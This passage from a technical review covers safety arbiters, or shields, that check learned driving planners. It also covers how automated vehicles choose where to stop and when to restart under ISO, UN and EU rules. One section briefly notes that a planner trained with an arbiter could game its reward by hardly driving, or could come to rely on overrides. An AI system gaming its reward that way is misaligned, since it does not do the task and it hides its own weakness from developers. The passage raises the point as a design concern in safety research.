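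Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where projection often put the system at the edge of the safe region. Few safe actions remained for the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row could use up nearly all of them. Rounding errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, so projection needs its own backup, such as the rest of the previous plan. It also needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for braking rates but hard for discrete commands such as "left" and "slower".

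With masking, the arbiter checks the options before the planner chooses one. Suppose the options are highway-env's five commands. *Left* would cross the motorcycle's path, *right* would lead onto the pavement, and *faster* would shorten the time to the van. *Idle* fails too, because if the car waited another half second before braking at 6 m/s², it would stop only 4 cm from the van. The arbiter can therefore allow only *slower*, provided that the command brakes hard enough.

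Masking works best when several commands pass the arbiter's check, because the planner can then pick the one that suits the trip. The arbiter has to check every command at every step, so its work grows in proportion to the number of commands. If no command passes, the car still needs a fallback.

Masking is much less developed for continuous steering and braking. Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the planner's whole range of actions into the safe range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the car can accelerate at anything from −9 to +3 m/s², the centre is −3 m/s². The safe range in the street scene runs from −9 to −4.6 m/s² and does not contain that value, so the formula doesn't work when the car has to brake hard.

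### The benchmark on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a drone hovering. They used five learning algorithms with ten random starts each, and gave every method the same safe region. All three methods kept the system safe throughout training, while unprotected planners kept breaking the limits even after they had stopped improving.

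On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest reward on average and intervened least. Krasowski and colleagues found this method the easiest to implement for continuous actions. They would recommend projection only to designers who already have a suitable optimiser, and they found masking simple and effective when the planner has a short list of commands.

The ranking may not carry over to traffic. A hovering drone has no traffic behind it, so an abrupt random correction reduces its reward only slightly. Two other papers cited in the survey suggest choosing the replacement more deliberately. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that a prepared fail-safe action outperformed random safe actions in controlling energy systems. Fisac and colleagues (2019) argue that in uncertain real-world conditions, the action that moves furthest from danger is a better choice than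 the one closest to the proposed action.

### A shield with an answer for every state

Researchers often call this kind of arbiter a shield. In the version Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018, engineers work out the safe actions before the machine runs. They divide its possible situations into a finite number of states and mark those in which it has crashed. Software then marks every state in which all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more to mark. For each unmarked state, the shield stores the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

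While the car is driving, the arbiter only has to look up the current state. If the car starts in an unmarked state, it always has a stored alternative, whatever the planner proposes. If the planner submits a ranked list of actions, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

The table quickly becomes too large as vehicles are added. With 100 possible distances to the vehicle ahead and 30 possible speeds for each of the two vehicles, there are 90,000 states. Adding a following vehicle, with its own distance and speed, raises the number to 270 million, and adding one in the next lane raises it to 810 billion. Krasowski and colleagues therefore regard this kind of shield as practical only for small sets of states. A related method that handles continuous speeds and distances is unworkable with more than about four of these quantities.

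Old sensor data cause a different kind of failure. If the data are 0.2 seconds old, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 2.8 m past the position the arbiter uses to look up an action. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle such delays and applies shields to simulated cars. To allow for a delay, a shield has to choose an action that is safe in every state the car may have reached since the measurement, so fewer actions qualify. It also can't reliably select a safe action in conditions its designers left out, such as ice or a trailer.

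### Trying the next-best behaviour first

Other designs do without an answer for every state and try several kinds of replacement in a fixed order. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, use an arbitration graph, which is a tree of driving behaviours such as following the lane, changing lane and parking. Each behaviour has one condition for starting it and another for continuing it. The software ranks the behaviours that apply, computes a trajectory for the best one and checks it. If the check fails, the car tries these options in turn:

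1. The next-best ordinary behaviour, such as following the lane instead of leaving it.
2. The rest of the last planned trajectory, which covers a brief fault in which the planner produces nothing usable.
3. The last fail-safe trajectory, which serves as the reserve plan.
4. An emergency stop, which the software does not check.

Spieker and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. They deliberately made the condition for starting a lane change too lenient, so that the car would try to move in front of a vehicle approaching from close behind in the next lane. Without the check, the car began the lane change 1.9 seconds into the scene and collided at 5.3 seconds. With the check, the software rejected the lane change and chose to follow the lane instead, so the car slowed down and changed lanes after the other vehicle had passed.

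The car avoided the crash without an emergency stop because an ordinary behaviour was still available. A driver behind would have seen it slow in its lane, which is much easier to deal with than a sudden halt. But the test was a single scripted scene, and the car never had to use the fail-safe trajectory or the emergency stop. The test shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often it would help.

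The order also has a drawback, because the car executes the first option that passes even if one further down the list would do less harm. All the checked options rely on the same picture of the surroundings, so a single sensor fault may rule them all out. The car then has only the emergency stop, which takes no account of the driver behind or of where the car will come to rest. Spieker and colleagues include it for cases where the assumptions behind the fail-safe trajectory no longer hold.

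### SafetyNet's rule-based substitute

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang et al., 2021) describes an earlier system that tried this kind of substitution on public roads. Its planner learned from 300 hours of human driving, and a simple layer of rules checks the planner's output. The rules cover what the car can physically do, traffic law and the risk of collision. If a trajectory breaks a rule, the software generates others that stay in the lane and either keep a set speed, keep a set distance or make an emergency stop. It discards any that break the same rules and executes the remaining one most similar to the learned trajectory.

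Choosing the permitted trajectory most similar to the rejected one is projection onto a short list. It avoids the optimiser's rounding problems, but similarity to a rejected plan is an odd measure of quality. If the learned planner proposes passing the van at full speed, the most similar permitted trajectory will usually be the one that keeps the car moving fastest for longest. That is easier for the driver behind but leaves the smallest permitted margin ahead.

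Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without the fallback layer on simulated versions of recorded urban drives. The table lists events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Much slower than the human driver, and behind the human's position | 213.9 | 277.0 |

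Collisions fell by 95%. Uncomfortable braking also fell. The system can order emergency stops, but its rules also reject jerky trajectories. However, overly cautious driving increased by 29.5%.

The collision figures may still be too favourable. Other vehicles in the simulation could brake to avoid the car, so the figures may include few cases where a following driver reacts too late. The layer also missed some hazards ahead. In one failure, the learned planner had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could no longer leave a comfortable gap. The rules set no minimum distance from the edge of the lane, so every earlier step had passed the checks.

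Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate, the car would have fewer than one collision on average in 150 miles even without a safety driver, so the road test could not confirm the safety figure. The test does show that the car used fallback actions regularly, so any weakness in them would affect everyday driving.

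### Choosing the action with the least proximity risk

The rule can be simpler when the planner has only a few commands to choose from. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests a shield on highway merging and three other tasks in highway-env. When the planner's command is too risky, the shield instead executes the command with the lowest predicted proximity risk, a measure based on the distance to the nearest vehicle.

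The limit on risk changes during the trip. The car starts with a budget of total risk, and the basic limit for each step is

τ = remaining budget / remaining steps

With a budget of 10 units for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 units per step. If the car has used 8 units after 50 steps, the limit falls to 0.04. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further.

The shield reduced the average collision rate from 11.2% to 1.2% on the merging task and from 8.2% to 0.7% across all four tasks. The benefit varied greatly with the traffic. In the second most changeable merging traffic, the collision rate fell from 19.9% to 1.9%. In the most changeable traffic, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

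The guarantee depends on Tomashevskiy's explicit assumption that every state offers a fallback action within the current limit. This assumption is weakest when the car most needs a fallback. After several close encounters, the car has used up much of its budget, so its limit is low, and it may still be in the traffic that caused them. If no command meets the limit, the shield can still execute the least risky one, but the guarantee no longer applies.

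Distance is also an incomplete measure of danger. An autonomous vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would reach a stationary van 20 m ahead in 1.4 seconds, while a car following 10 m behind at the same speed gets no closer. A rule based only on distance to the nearest vehicle would treat the car behind as the greater risk. A better rule would choose among the same few commands using predicted collisions and their severity, as in the scoring of consequences described earlier.

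### A ladder that begins with a stop

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for robots in general whose fallback sequence starts with a stop. A learned model ranks up to 16 candidate actions, and a separate check with fixed rules removes the unsafe ones. If no candidates remain, the robot stops safely, then briefly reverses to the last state in which it had an acceptable action. If that fails, it replans with more candidates, and finally it asks a human to take over by remote control.

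Zhong and colleagues assume that engineers have certified a braking manoeuvre for every state in the robot's operating range, so the safe stop always works in their design. As with a reserve plan, the arbiter also accepts an action only if the robot can still perform the manoeuvre afterwards. Engineers may be able to certify the manoeuvre for a slow warehouse robot, since its speed, load and floor are known.

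For a car, the certificate would have to cover every combination of speed, grip, bend and stopping place, and also the driver behind. The simulation by Brettin and colleagues showed that even a moderate stop can often end in a rear-end collision in ordinary city traffic. Counting such collisions would exclude a large part of normal traffic from the certificate, while ignoring them would mean certifying a manoeuvre that can injure people. The level crossing adds a further difficulty because the best braking rate there can change within a second.

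The recovery step also needs to change for road vehicles. A robot arm can usually retrace its path, but a car that reverses in its lane may hit a vehicle stopped behind it. For these reasons, the order of the arbitration graph suits a road vehicle better, because the car first looks for a safe way to continue driving and stops if it finds none.

Zhong and colleagues tested their system on simulated object-handling tasks, not on road vehicles. The fixed check reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 18% to 4%, but raised the share in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%. Adding the learned ranking lowered these rates to 3% and 9%. It also reduced use of the fallback ladder from 11% of cases to 8%, so a better first choice also reduces the need for fallbacks.

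### When the right stop has the lower score

The vehicle also has to carry out the fallback action when a monitor requests it. In one simulated scene in *AutoAgent0*, animals crossed the road in front of the car, and a monitor based on RSS correctly requested braking. The car kept going because the software would replace the planner's trajectory only with a higher-scoring one, and the braking trajectory scored lower. Later braking did not prevent the collisions.

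The system's own arbiter can choose a stop even if stopping does not have the highest score. It rejected forward motion, held the car still until the animals had crossed and then continued without a collision. Stopping was the right response here because the hazard would clear on its own within seconds, and every trajectory that kept the car moving led towards it. The score rewards progress, so it put stopping at a disadvantage even though the car needed to stay still.

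When a construction site blocked the lane, the vehicle had to go round it rather than wait. The planner on its own got stuck there after 47.9% of the route, while the complete system got past. An arbiter therefore needs to predict whether a hazard will clear, but it can stop first in either case if stopping is safe for the traffic behind.

*AutoAgent0* also compares the system with six other ways of monitoring the same planner. The planner completed 63.8% of routes successfully on its own and 83.8% with the new system. All six alternatives did worse than the planner alone, completing between 46.3% and 61.3%. But they could intervene only when they beat the planner's score, so the comparison cannot show how well they would have done with a real veto.

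### How many candidates to check

Choosing better among the available manoeuvres can improve a fallback more than adding new ones. The library in *AutoAgent0* contains 15 manoeuvres, including lane changes, reversing and a three-point turn. When the software picked at random among those available, the car had 0.210 collisions per route, compared with 0.050 when it simply braked, and it completed slightly fewer routes. Zhong and colleagues' robot succeeded in 62% of attempts, but choosing with hindsight from the same number of candidates would have raised this to 74%.

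The car also keeps moving while the computer checks candidates. On the robot's onboard computer, Zhong and colleagues' learned model took 78 milliseconds to process the scene and another 31 milliseconds to check each candidate. With 16 candidates, a decision typically took 590 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 8.2 m in that time.

In the street scene, if the arbiter takes 590 milliseconds to rank 16 candidate actions before it commands the stop at 6 m/s², the car hits the van at about 14 km/h. With four candidates, the delay is about 200 milliseconds and the car stops 4 m short of the van.

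A language model is slower still. *AutoAgent0* uses one to choose recovery manoeuvres, and a typical request took 4.7 seconds with the model used in its main tests. The simulator paused during each request. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 65 m in that time, so the reported safety gains do not apply to an emergency on the road unless something else controls the car until the model responds.

Zhong and colleagues deal with this by keeping the slow ranking out of the control loop. The robot uses the latest ranking if it is recent enough. Otherwise, it takes the planner's first proposal and applies only the fixed check, which takes 14 milliseconds. A car could do the same by preparing one good fallback first and comparing others only if time remains. The arbiter would then always have an action to execute, and could use extra computing time to improve the choice without delaying braking.

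### Switching back and forth

An arbiter that chooses again at every step may keep switching between actions. Suppose the car is allowed to move into the left lane if the gap there is at least 20 m, and the sensors measure 20.3 m, then 19.8 m, then 20.2 m. The car starts to move left, returns, and starts again. Nearby drivers cannot tell what it is doing, and each change uses up time and distance.

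*AutoAgent0* reports that, with braking as the only fallback, failed planner proposals triggered a recovery 54.2 times per kilometre. With the full set of recovery manoeuvres, the rate fell to 20.3 per kilometre. Braking held the car back but did not resolve the problem, so the planner faced it again as soon as it regained control.

One remedy is to make a manoeuvre easier to continue than to start. The car might need a gap of 25 m to begin the lane change but only 20 m to continue it. An arbitration graph allows this because it has separate conditions for starting and continuing. *AutoAgent0* likewise keeps the car on an accepted recovery trajectory until the trajectory is finished, unless a new hazard appears or the car stops making progress.

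A change of plan should also respond to new information. In one *AutoAgent0* run, a small language model switched from creeping forward to swerving left and back to creeping, while still misjudging how the vehicle blocking the road was moving. The run ended with a collision and a timeout. In the same situation, a larger model reversed to make room after its first attempts failed, then passed on the right.

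Damping the switches can be dangerous if it delays the first intervention. Another monitor in *AutoAgent0* had to detect high uncertainty in three consecutive updates before slowing the car. In a scene with a pedestrian in the lane, the warning did not last that long and the car hit the pedestrian. If updates came every half second, such a rule would delay the response by at least a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m. It is safer to let the arbiter intervene immediately and require several good updates before the planner takes over again.

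### Planners that lean on the arbiter

A planner trained with an arbiter in place may never learn to drive safely without it. Suppose the planner proposes overtaking into the path of a motorcycle, the arbiter brakes instead, and the car earns a high reward for avoiding a crash. If the training software credits that reward to the overtaking proposal, the planner learns to propose overtaking again.

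As a simple correction, Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the arbiter intervened. On the drone task, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. It also beat the average of the planners trained without an arbiter. Crediting the reward to the action the drone actually carried out worked less well, since it helped with projection but harmed learning with replacement.

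A planner might learn to avoid the penalty by hardly driving at all, because a car standing at the side of the road never triggers the arbiter. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the method could fail altogether if the planner learns to earn reward without doing the task.

A good fallback can also make a poor planner harder for developers to notice. In the SafetyNet simulations, collisions stayed close to zero with the fallback layer on, even when the planner had learned from only five hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues see this as an advantage, because developers can try out immature planners. But developers can learn little about the planner from the complete system's collision rate, so they need to track the override rate as well.

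The override rate matters because no arbiter catches every unsafe proposal. If an arbiter misses one in 100 and the planner makes 10 unsafe proposals per 1,000 miles, one gets through every 10,000 miles on average. If the planner comes to rely on the arbiter and makes 100 per 1,000 miles, one gets through every 1,000 miles, even though the arbiter's miss rate hasn't changed.

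## Deciding where to stop and when to move again

The car keeps driving after many overrides, but others end the trip, for example because a sensor has failed, the car is running on backup power or the fog is thicker than its designers allowed for. The car then needs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which may take it several hundred metres, and somewhere to stay until it can drive on or someone collects it.

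### Three types of stop

ISO 23793-1, a standard for cars and other light vehicles from the international standards body ISO (2024), classifies these manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. Part 2 is meant to set minimum requirements for the road-shoulder stop. ISO registered it as a new project in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, still describe it as a draft.

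| Type | What the vehicle does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Brakes without steering | Brakes |
| 2. In-lane stop | Brakes while following its lane | Brakes, steering and lane detection |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lanes and stops on the shoulder | All of the above, power to the wheels, and detection of nearby traffic and free space |

Stopping in a straight line can take the car out of its lane even on a gentle bend. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 96 m to stop. If it covers that distance in a straight line on a motorway bend of 1,000 m radius, it ends up about 4.7 m from the centre of its lane, in the next lane or off the road. A British guide to remotely operated vehicles, quoted by Brettin and colleagues in their 2026 paper, calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

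ISO 23793-1 gives basic principles for choosing a type of MRM but does not cover how to detect a failure or decide to begin the manoeuvre. ISO explains that too many different events can trigger an MRM and that the industry has not agreed how to classify them. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 triggers in three groups: failures under permitted operating conditions, reaching the limit of those conditions, and events the designers did not consider. The trigger affects the choice of where to stop because it determines which of the capabilities in the table the vehicle still has.

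### Changing type during the manoeuvre

Suppose a car in the left lane of a three-lane motorway loses its main power supply at 100 km/h, and its backup lasts 20 seconds. To reach the shoulder, it has to move sideways three times, which takes about five seconds each time. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another seven seconds, so the manoeuvre needs 22 seconds if the car keeps its speed until it is on the shoulder. It can save two seconds by starting to brake during the last move. But if a truck alongside holds it in the middle lane until second 13, the backup has only enough time left for braking, so the car has to stop in the middle lane.

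In this example, the in-lane stop is the backup for the shoulder stop, so the arbiter must keep enough power for it throughout. The arbiter should also never start a lane change that the car may be unable to finish, because a car stopped across two lanes blocks both.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, similarly says that a vehicle should be able to make a controlled stop at every moment of a fallback. A vehicle that can travel at 120 km/h should keep enough power to stop from that speed. Once stopped, the vehicle should be able to stay still without power.

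The consortium did not specify when a vehicle should give up trying to park and instead stop in its path, and asked standards bodies to develop criteria. One possible rule, from a patent claim recorded by Prosecution Insights, is that the vehicle switches to a lower type of MRM when its speed falls below a set value. This may make sense on a motorway, where a slow car needs a much larger gap to change lanes, but on a city street it could make a car stop in its lane just short of a free parking bay.

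### When the lane is the right place

The consortium prefers parking outside the traffic lanes whenever the vehicle can steer, brake, move under power and detect its surroundings well enough. But it lists several situations where stopping in the path is better or is the only option.

Some of these concern the vehicle. A car with a broken axle or a steering motor that does not respond to commands may not reach the roadside. If several redundant sensors give contradictory readings, the software cannot tell whether the path there is clear. A swarm of insects can blind many sensors at once, and after a cyberattack with no known countermeasure, nobody can trust the software to change lanes. In the last two cases the driving system is disabled, and the consortium argues for stopping because letting the car coast could end in a collision.

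Other cases involve the car's surroundings. Stop-and-go traffic can keep it from reaching the roadside before its backup power runs out. A fallen tree may block both the road and the shoulder, floodwater may cover them, or a sudden snowstorm may hide them.

A passenger can also press an emergency stop button because of a fire or a threat from another passenger. The consortium does not count this as a fallback, since the driving system has not failed. But the stopped car faces the same dangers from other traffic, so the designer still has to plan for them.

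### Getting there and standing there

A good stopping place may be dangerous to reach. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2024) therefore advises choosing the manoeuvre and the stopping place together, for the lowest overall risk. A simple way to write this is

R = M + w·T

where M is the risk of the manoeuvre, w the risk per minute of standing in that place and T the number of minutes the vehicle will stand there.

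Suppose, using invented numbers, that an in-lane stop has a manoeuvre risk of 1 unit and a standing risk of 0.5 units per minute, while a shoulder stop has 3 units and 0.1 per minute. The total risks are equal if the car stands for five minutes. If a recovery truck takes half an hour, the total is 16 units for the in-lane stop and 6 for the shoulder stop. If the problem clears after one minute, the in-lane stop is better, at 1.5 units against 3.1. An arbiter therefore needs an estimate of how long the vehicle will be stationary, which depends on the fault and on how quickly help can arrive.

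BSI has also ranked types of stopping place by standing risk. In the version García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues give in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, designated parking areas carry the lowest risk, followed in order by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks a traffic lane carries the highest risk. Weather, traffic, the shape of the road and the vehicle's load can change the risk of a particular place.

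### A motorway with a shoulder

Kröger and Brettin regard the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway. The vehicle is out of the lanes, and it can do much of its braking there instead of in front of fast traffic. But the shoulder may be too narrow, or a barrier may leave passengers no room to get out. A snowstorm could also take many automated vehicles outside their permitted conditions and send them all to the same shoulder at once.

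Once the car has stopped, a remote operator may have three options: leave it there, return it to traffic, or drive it with reduced capability ("limp" it) to the next exit or parking area. Leaving it may be best even after the cause of the stop has gone. For example, a car that stopped for heavy rain can drive again when the rain ends, but Kröger and Brettin point out that rejoining fast traffic may be riskier than staying.

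According to the paper, there is a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, either back into normal driving or to the shoulder. But moving it can also make things worse. The operator's connection might drop halfway, the fault might make the car swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who expect it to stay still might be surprised when it moves. The paper illustrates these choices with a diagram of risk levels, but the levels are not measurements, and their order could change with real data.

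### A motorway without a shoulder

If there is no shoulder, the car can either stop in the lane or drive slowly to the next place off the road. Where traffic travels at 100 km/h, a stationary car would be hit at up to 100 km/h, while a car moving at 60 km/h would be hit at up to 40 km/h. If harm rises with the square of the impact speed, the moving car's worst collision does 16% as much harm as the stationary car's. At 6 km/h the figure is 88%, so crawling along a motorway lane is hardly safer than stopping in it and only makes sense over a short distance.

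García and colleagues propose building places for these vehicles to stop. An emergency refuge lane runs alongside the hard shoulder, on the side away from traffic, and holds several vehicles in a row. English motorways that open the shoulder to traffic at busy times have similar emergency areas, but each holds only one vehicle. A safe harbour is a small car park inside a motorway junction, behind a barrier.

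To find out how long each space in a refuge lane should be, García and colleagues had three people drive their own cars past a parked car and pull in ahead of it, ten times at each of three speeds. At 30 km/h, the car and the gap behind it took up between 12.4 and 12.9 m on average, so they recommend at least 13 m per space. The tests used human drivers and cars that were working normally, and the researchers acknowledge that a vehicle with badly damaged sensors may need more room.

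A refuge lane also needs a clear stretch of shoulder before it, because slowing from 100 to 30 km/h at 3.4 m/s² takes about 103 m. The design therefore helps most on roads that already have a continuous shoulder. Roads without one would need extra width for vehicles to slow down and speed up.

The capacity of a safe harbour depends on the distance between the exit and entrance ramps. With tight ramps of 50 m radius, a distance of 125 m leaves room for 12 spaces, 150 m for 30 and 250 m for 100. García and colleagues would not build one at 125 m because a refuge lane could work almost as well there. Many road design standards forbid extra entrances along a ramp, so authorities might have to change them before building a safe harbour.

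Both proposals reduce the danger of standing near traffic but add the danger of driving further with a fault. If refuges are 1 km apart, a car that has just passed one needs two minutes to reach the next at 30 km/h, so a car with 20 seconds of backup power would not get there. Nobody yet knows how many refuges automated vehicles will need, and no one has tested the designs with automated traffic on a large scale.

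### A city street

Kröger and Brettin consider an in-lane stop less critical in a city because traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. Under the square rule, a collision at 50 km/h does a quarter of the harm of one at 100 km/h. They would still move the car out of the lane if possible, unless moving it would add risk. Once the car is at the roadside, the operator usually has time to have it collected.

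They treat urban and rural roads together for simplicity, but this is hard to justify when choosing where to stop. A country road may have a 100 km/h limit, blind bends and no shoulder, so a car stopped there can be in nearly as much danger as on a motorway.

City streets have more possible stopping places, but stopping in more of them endangers or obstructs other people. A car stopped in a cycle lane pushes cyclists into traffic. One stopped on tram tracks, as in the incidents Tandon and colleagues collected, blocks trams, which cannot steer around it. A designer can mark tracks, junctions and fire station exits on the map as places to avoid stopping, and make the car drive a little further to a parking bay or a quiet side road. If the car can no longer drive that far, stopping in a straight stretch of lane, where approaching drivers can see it, is better than stopping in the middle of a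 junction.

### Keeping a corridor free

Choosing where to stop is easier if the vehicle has prepared for it. One method for remotely driven vehicles is the free corridor, which Brettin and colleagues trace to three research groups. While the connection works, the operator must keep a stretch ahead of the vehicle free of obstacles. If the connection drops, the vehicle brakes to a stop inside that stretch.

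The corridor must be at least as long as the stopping distance. At 50 km/h, with half a second of delay and braking at 3.41 m/s², the stopping distance is 35 m. If only 25 m is free, the vehicle may go no faster than about 41 km/h. The corridor therefore limits the vehicle's speed, as the test for reserve plans does.

The corridor requires slower driving wherever traffic is dense. Braking at 6.5 m/s² would shorten it to 22 m at 50 km/h, but a following driver would then need a larger gap. The corridor doesn't protect the vehicle from being hit from behind, and a pedestrian can still step into it after the connection has dropped. An empty corridor may also end on a level crossing, so the designer has to check the stopping place as well as the path to it.

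Another approach is to send remotely driven vehicles only along routes with a good mobile signal. Brettin and colleagues object that manufacturers don't control the mobile masts or the number of people using the network. A good signal makes a disconnection less likely, but doesn't help the vehicle stop when one happens.

### Driving only where the vehicle can stop

Brettin and colleagues instead propose that a person may drive or assist a vehicle remotely only where the vehicle can carry out an adequate MRM without the connection. In their construction-site example, the operator may take the car through the roadworks only if an onboard system could still bring it to an adequate stop among the cones, workers and narrowed lanes. Before the car leaves the area where this is possible, either the operator must hand control back to the automated system or the car must begin its MRM.

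One proposal is a separate onboard system whose only job is the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). This contradicts ISO 23793-1, which treats the MRM as a function of the driving system. A separate system makes sense when roadworks put the main one outside the conditions it was designed for. It may also be easier to build, since it only has to stop the car, not complete the trip.

The main benefit is that the vehicle still has a workable response when it loses its connection. Developers can then handle the connection through ordinary quality management instead of having to prove that it almost never fails, which is probably impossible.

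This rule reduces the area of operation. Remote driving can extend that area only as far as the MRM system can cope, although companies often present it as a way to go wherever the automated system cannot. The MRM system therefore has to work in places that were too difficult for the main one. The vehicle also has to detect when it is leaving the permitted area. If it relies on a threshold, such as a signal delay of 250 milliseconds, it may cross back and forth repeatedly. Brettin and colleagues would consider exceptions for rescues and natural disasters, where staying put may be more dangerous. They illustrate the idea with an example but have not tested it on a vehicle.

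Kröger and Brettin, one of whom co-wrote that paper, raise the same idea for automated driving in general. If an MRM on some stretch of road would end in an unacceptable position, perhaps the car should not drive there at all, even if it can normally handle the road. A 2 km tunnel with no stopping places would then close a whole 20 km motorway route to the car, unless the car could reliably drive out of the tunnel after a fault. A manufacturer can keep such a route open by adding backup power and sensors, or a road authority can do so by building refuges.

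### What should count as a minimal risk condition

If a rule allows driving only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition (MRC), someone has to decide what is adequate. In his 2022 essay for Stanford CIS, Smith proposes as a minimum standard that a vehicle that cannot continue should have to stop outside the active traffic lanes, unless the surroundings or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it.

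The proposal affects how companies may describe their products. SAE International's J3016 grades automation by level. At level 3, a person must take over when prompted, while a level 4 system must reach an MRC without help. If any stop counts as an MRC, a system that can only brake in its lane qualifies as level 4. Smith notes that such a system has long been the standard example of level 3.

Smith would also classify some of the consortium's cases differently. When redundant sensors contradict each other, the consortium accepts a controlled stop in the path as a valid MRC. Smith would say that the driving system has failed, because the rest of the car could have reached the shoulder. He adds that such a failure does not always mean the design is bad. The stop may be the same under both views, but under Smith's the manufacturer has to count it as a failure.

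A rule about lanes is a rough measure of safety. A shoulder just beyond a blind bend may be more dangerous than a straight stretch of lane, and a car that will drive on within seconds may be safer staying where it is. The rule would still be a useful default because it would make the manufacturer explain each stop in a traffic lane. Brettin and colleagues expect that courts will likewise ask, after a crash, whether a less risky alternative was available.

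The United Nations rules, now Regulation No. 185, have meanwhile replaced "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft amendment in May 2026 replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". After Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco, Smith repeated his call in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and warned that J3016 might soon adopt the new term too, a change he regrets. SAE International does not appear to have made the change, as the April 2021 edition of J3016, which it still offers, keeps the old term.

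"Mitigated" is more accurate because it means only that the risk is lower, not that it is as low as possible, but it does not set the minimum standard that Smith wants. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the UN guidance, comes closer. It says that a driving system that leaves its permitted conditions must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. However, it does not define "safe", and it requires the system only to aim for such a stop.

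European law has had the same ambiguity. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines an MRM as stopping "in a safe condition" and equates that condition with an MRC. But its definition of an MRC is close to the one in J3016 and does not require the stop to be safe. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. According to the recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, the amendment adapted several definitions to fit the UN framework.

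Under the 2022 regulation, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure, and it must warn passengers and other road users, for example with its hazard lights.

### Leaving the stopped state

Under the same regulation, a vehicle may leave the MRC only after the driving system (through self-checks), an on-board or remote operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the MRM is gone. A similar rule applies after a crash.

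Kröger and Brettin point out that ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. There are good reasons for each position. A car that stopped for a passing shower can probably check the weather itself, and waiting for a person leaves it stopped in a risky place. But if a faulty sensor caused the stop, a self-check that uses the same sensor may wrongly find that it is safe to move.

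A human check has similar limits, because the remote operator sees the scene mainly through the vehicle's cameras and sensors. The operator may also be responsible for several vehicles and may have to go from doing nothing to understanding an unfamiliar problem within seconds. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely at first but expect fewer with experience. Requests can also arrive faster than people can answer them, which contributed to the San Francisco stoppages.

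National rules differ in how they divide the decision between vehicle and operator. According to Kröger and Brettin, in Germany and Switzerland the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and the operator checks and approves it. In Germany, the vehicle can also request an alternative from the operator, which goes ahead only if the vehicle accepts it. Smith raises the possibility of a deadlock in which the vehicle rejects everything the operator suggests. The German rules allow the operator to switch off the driving system if necessary. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a vehicle that cannot move itself.

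Even after the cause of the stop is gone, the vehicle still has to rejoin traffic safely. Suppose it accelerates at 2 m/s² on a motorway where others travel at 100 km/h. If it pulls into the lane from a standstill, a car behind that does not slow down gains 193 m on it before their speeds match. If it first reaches 80 km/h on the shoulder, the car behind gains only about 8 m, but the vehicle needs 123 m of free shoulder. It may not have that much room if it stopped just behind another stranded vehicle. The restart check should therefore cover the free shoulder ahead and the traffic approaching from behind, as well as whether the fault has cleared.

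Waiting is not always safe either. A shoulder that was quiet when the car stopped may become dangerous as traffic builds up or visibility falls, so the system should keep reassessing the location for as long as it can.

If the cause persists, the 2022 regulation allows an operator to request a move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby, using whatever still works. The driving system must make the move, because the regulation does not let a remote operator drive. If the vehicle has manual controls for such cases, a person at the scene can drive it at up to the same speed, or steer it with a remote control from within 10 m. At 6 km/h, a 50 m move takes half a minute. That distance may be enough to clear a junction but not to reach the next motorway exit.

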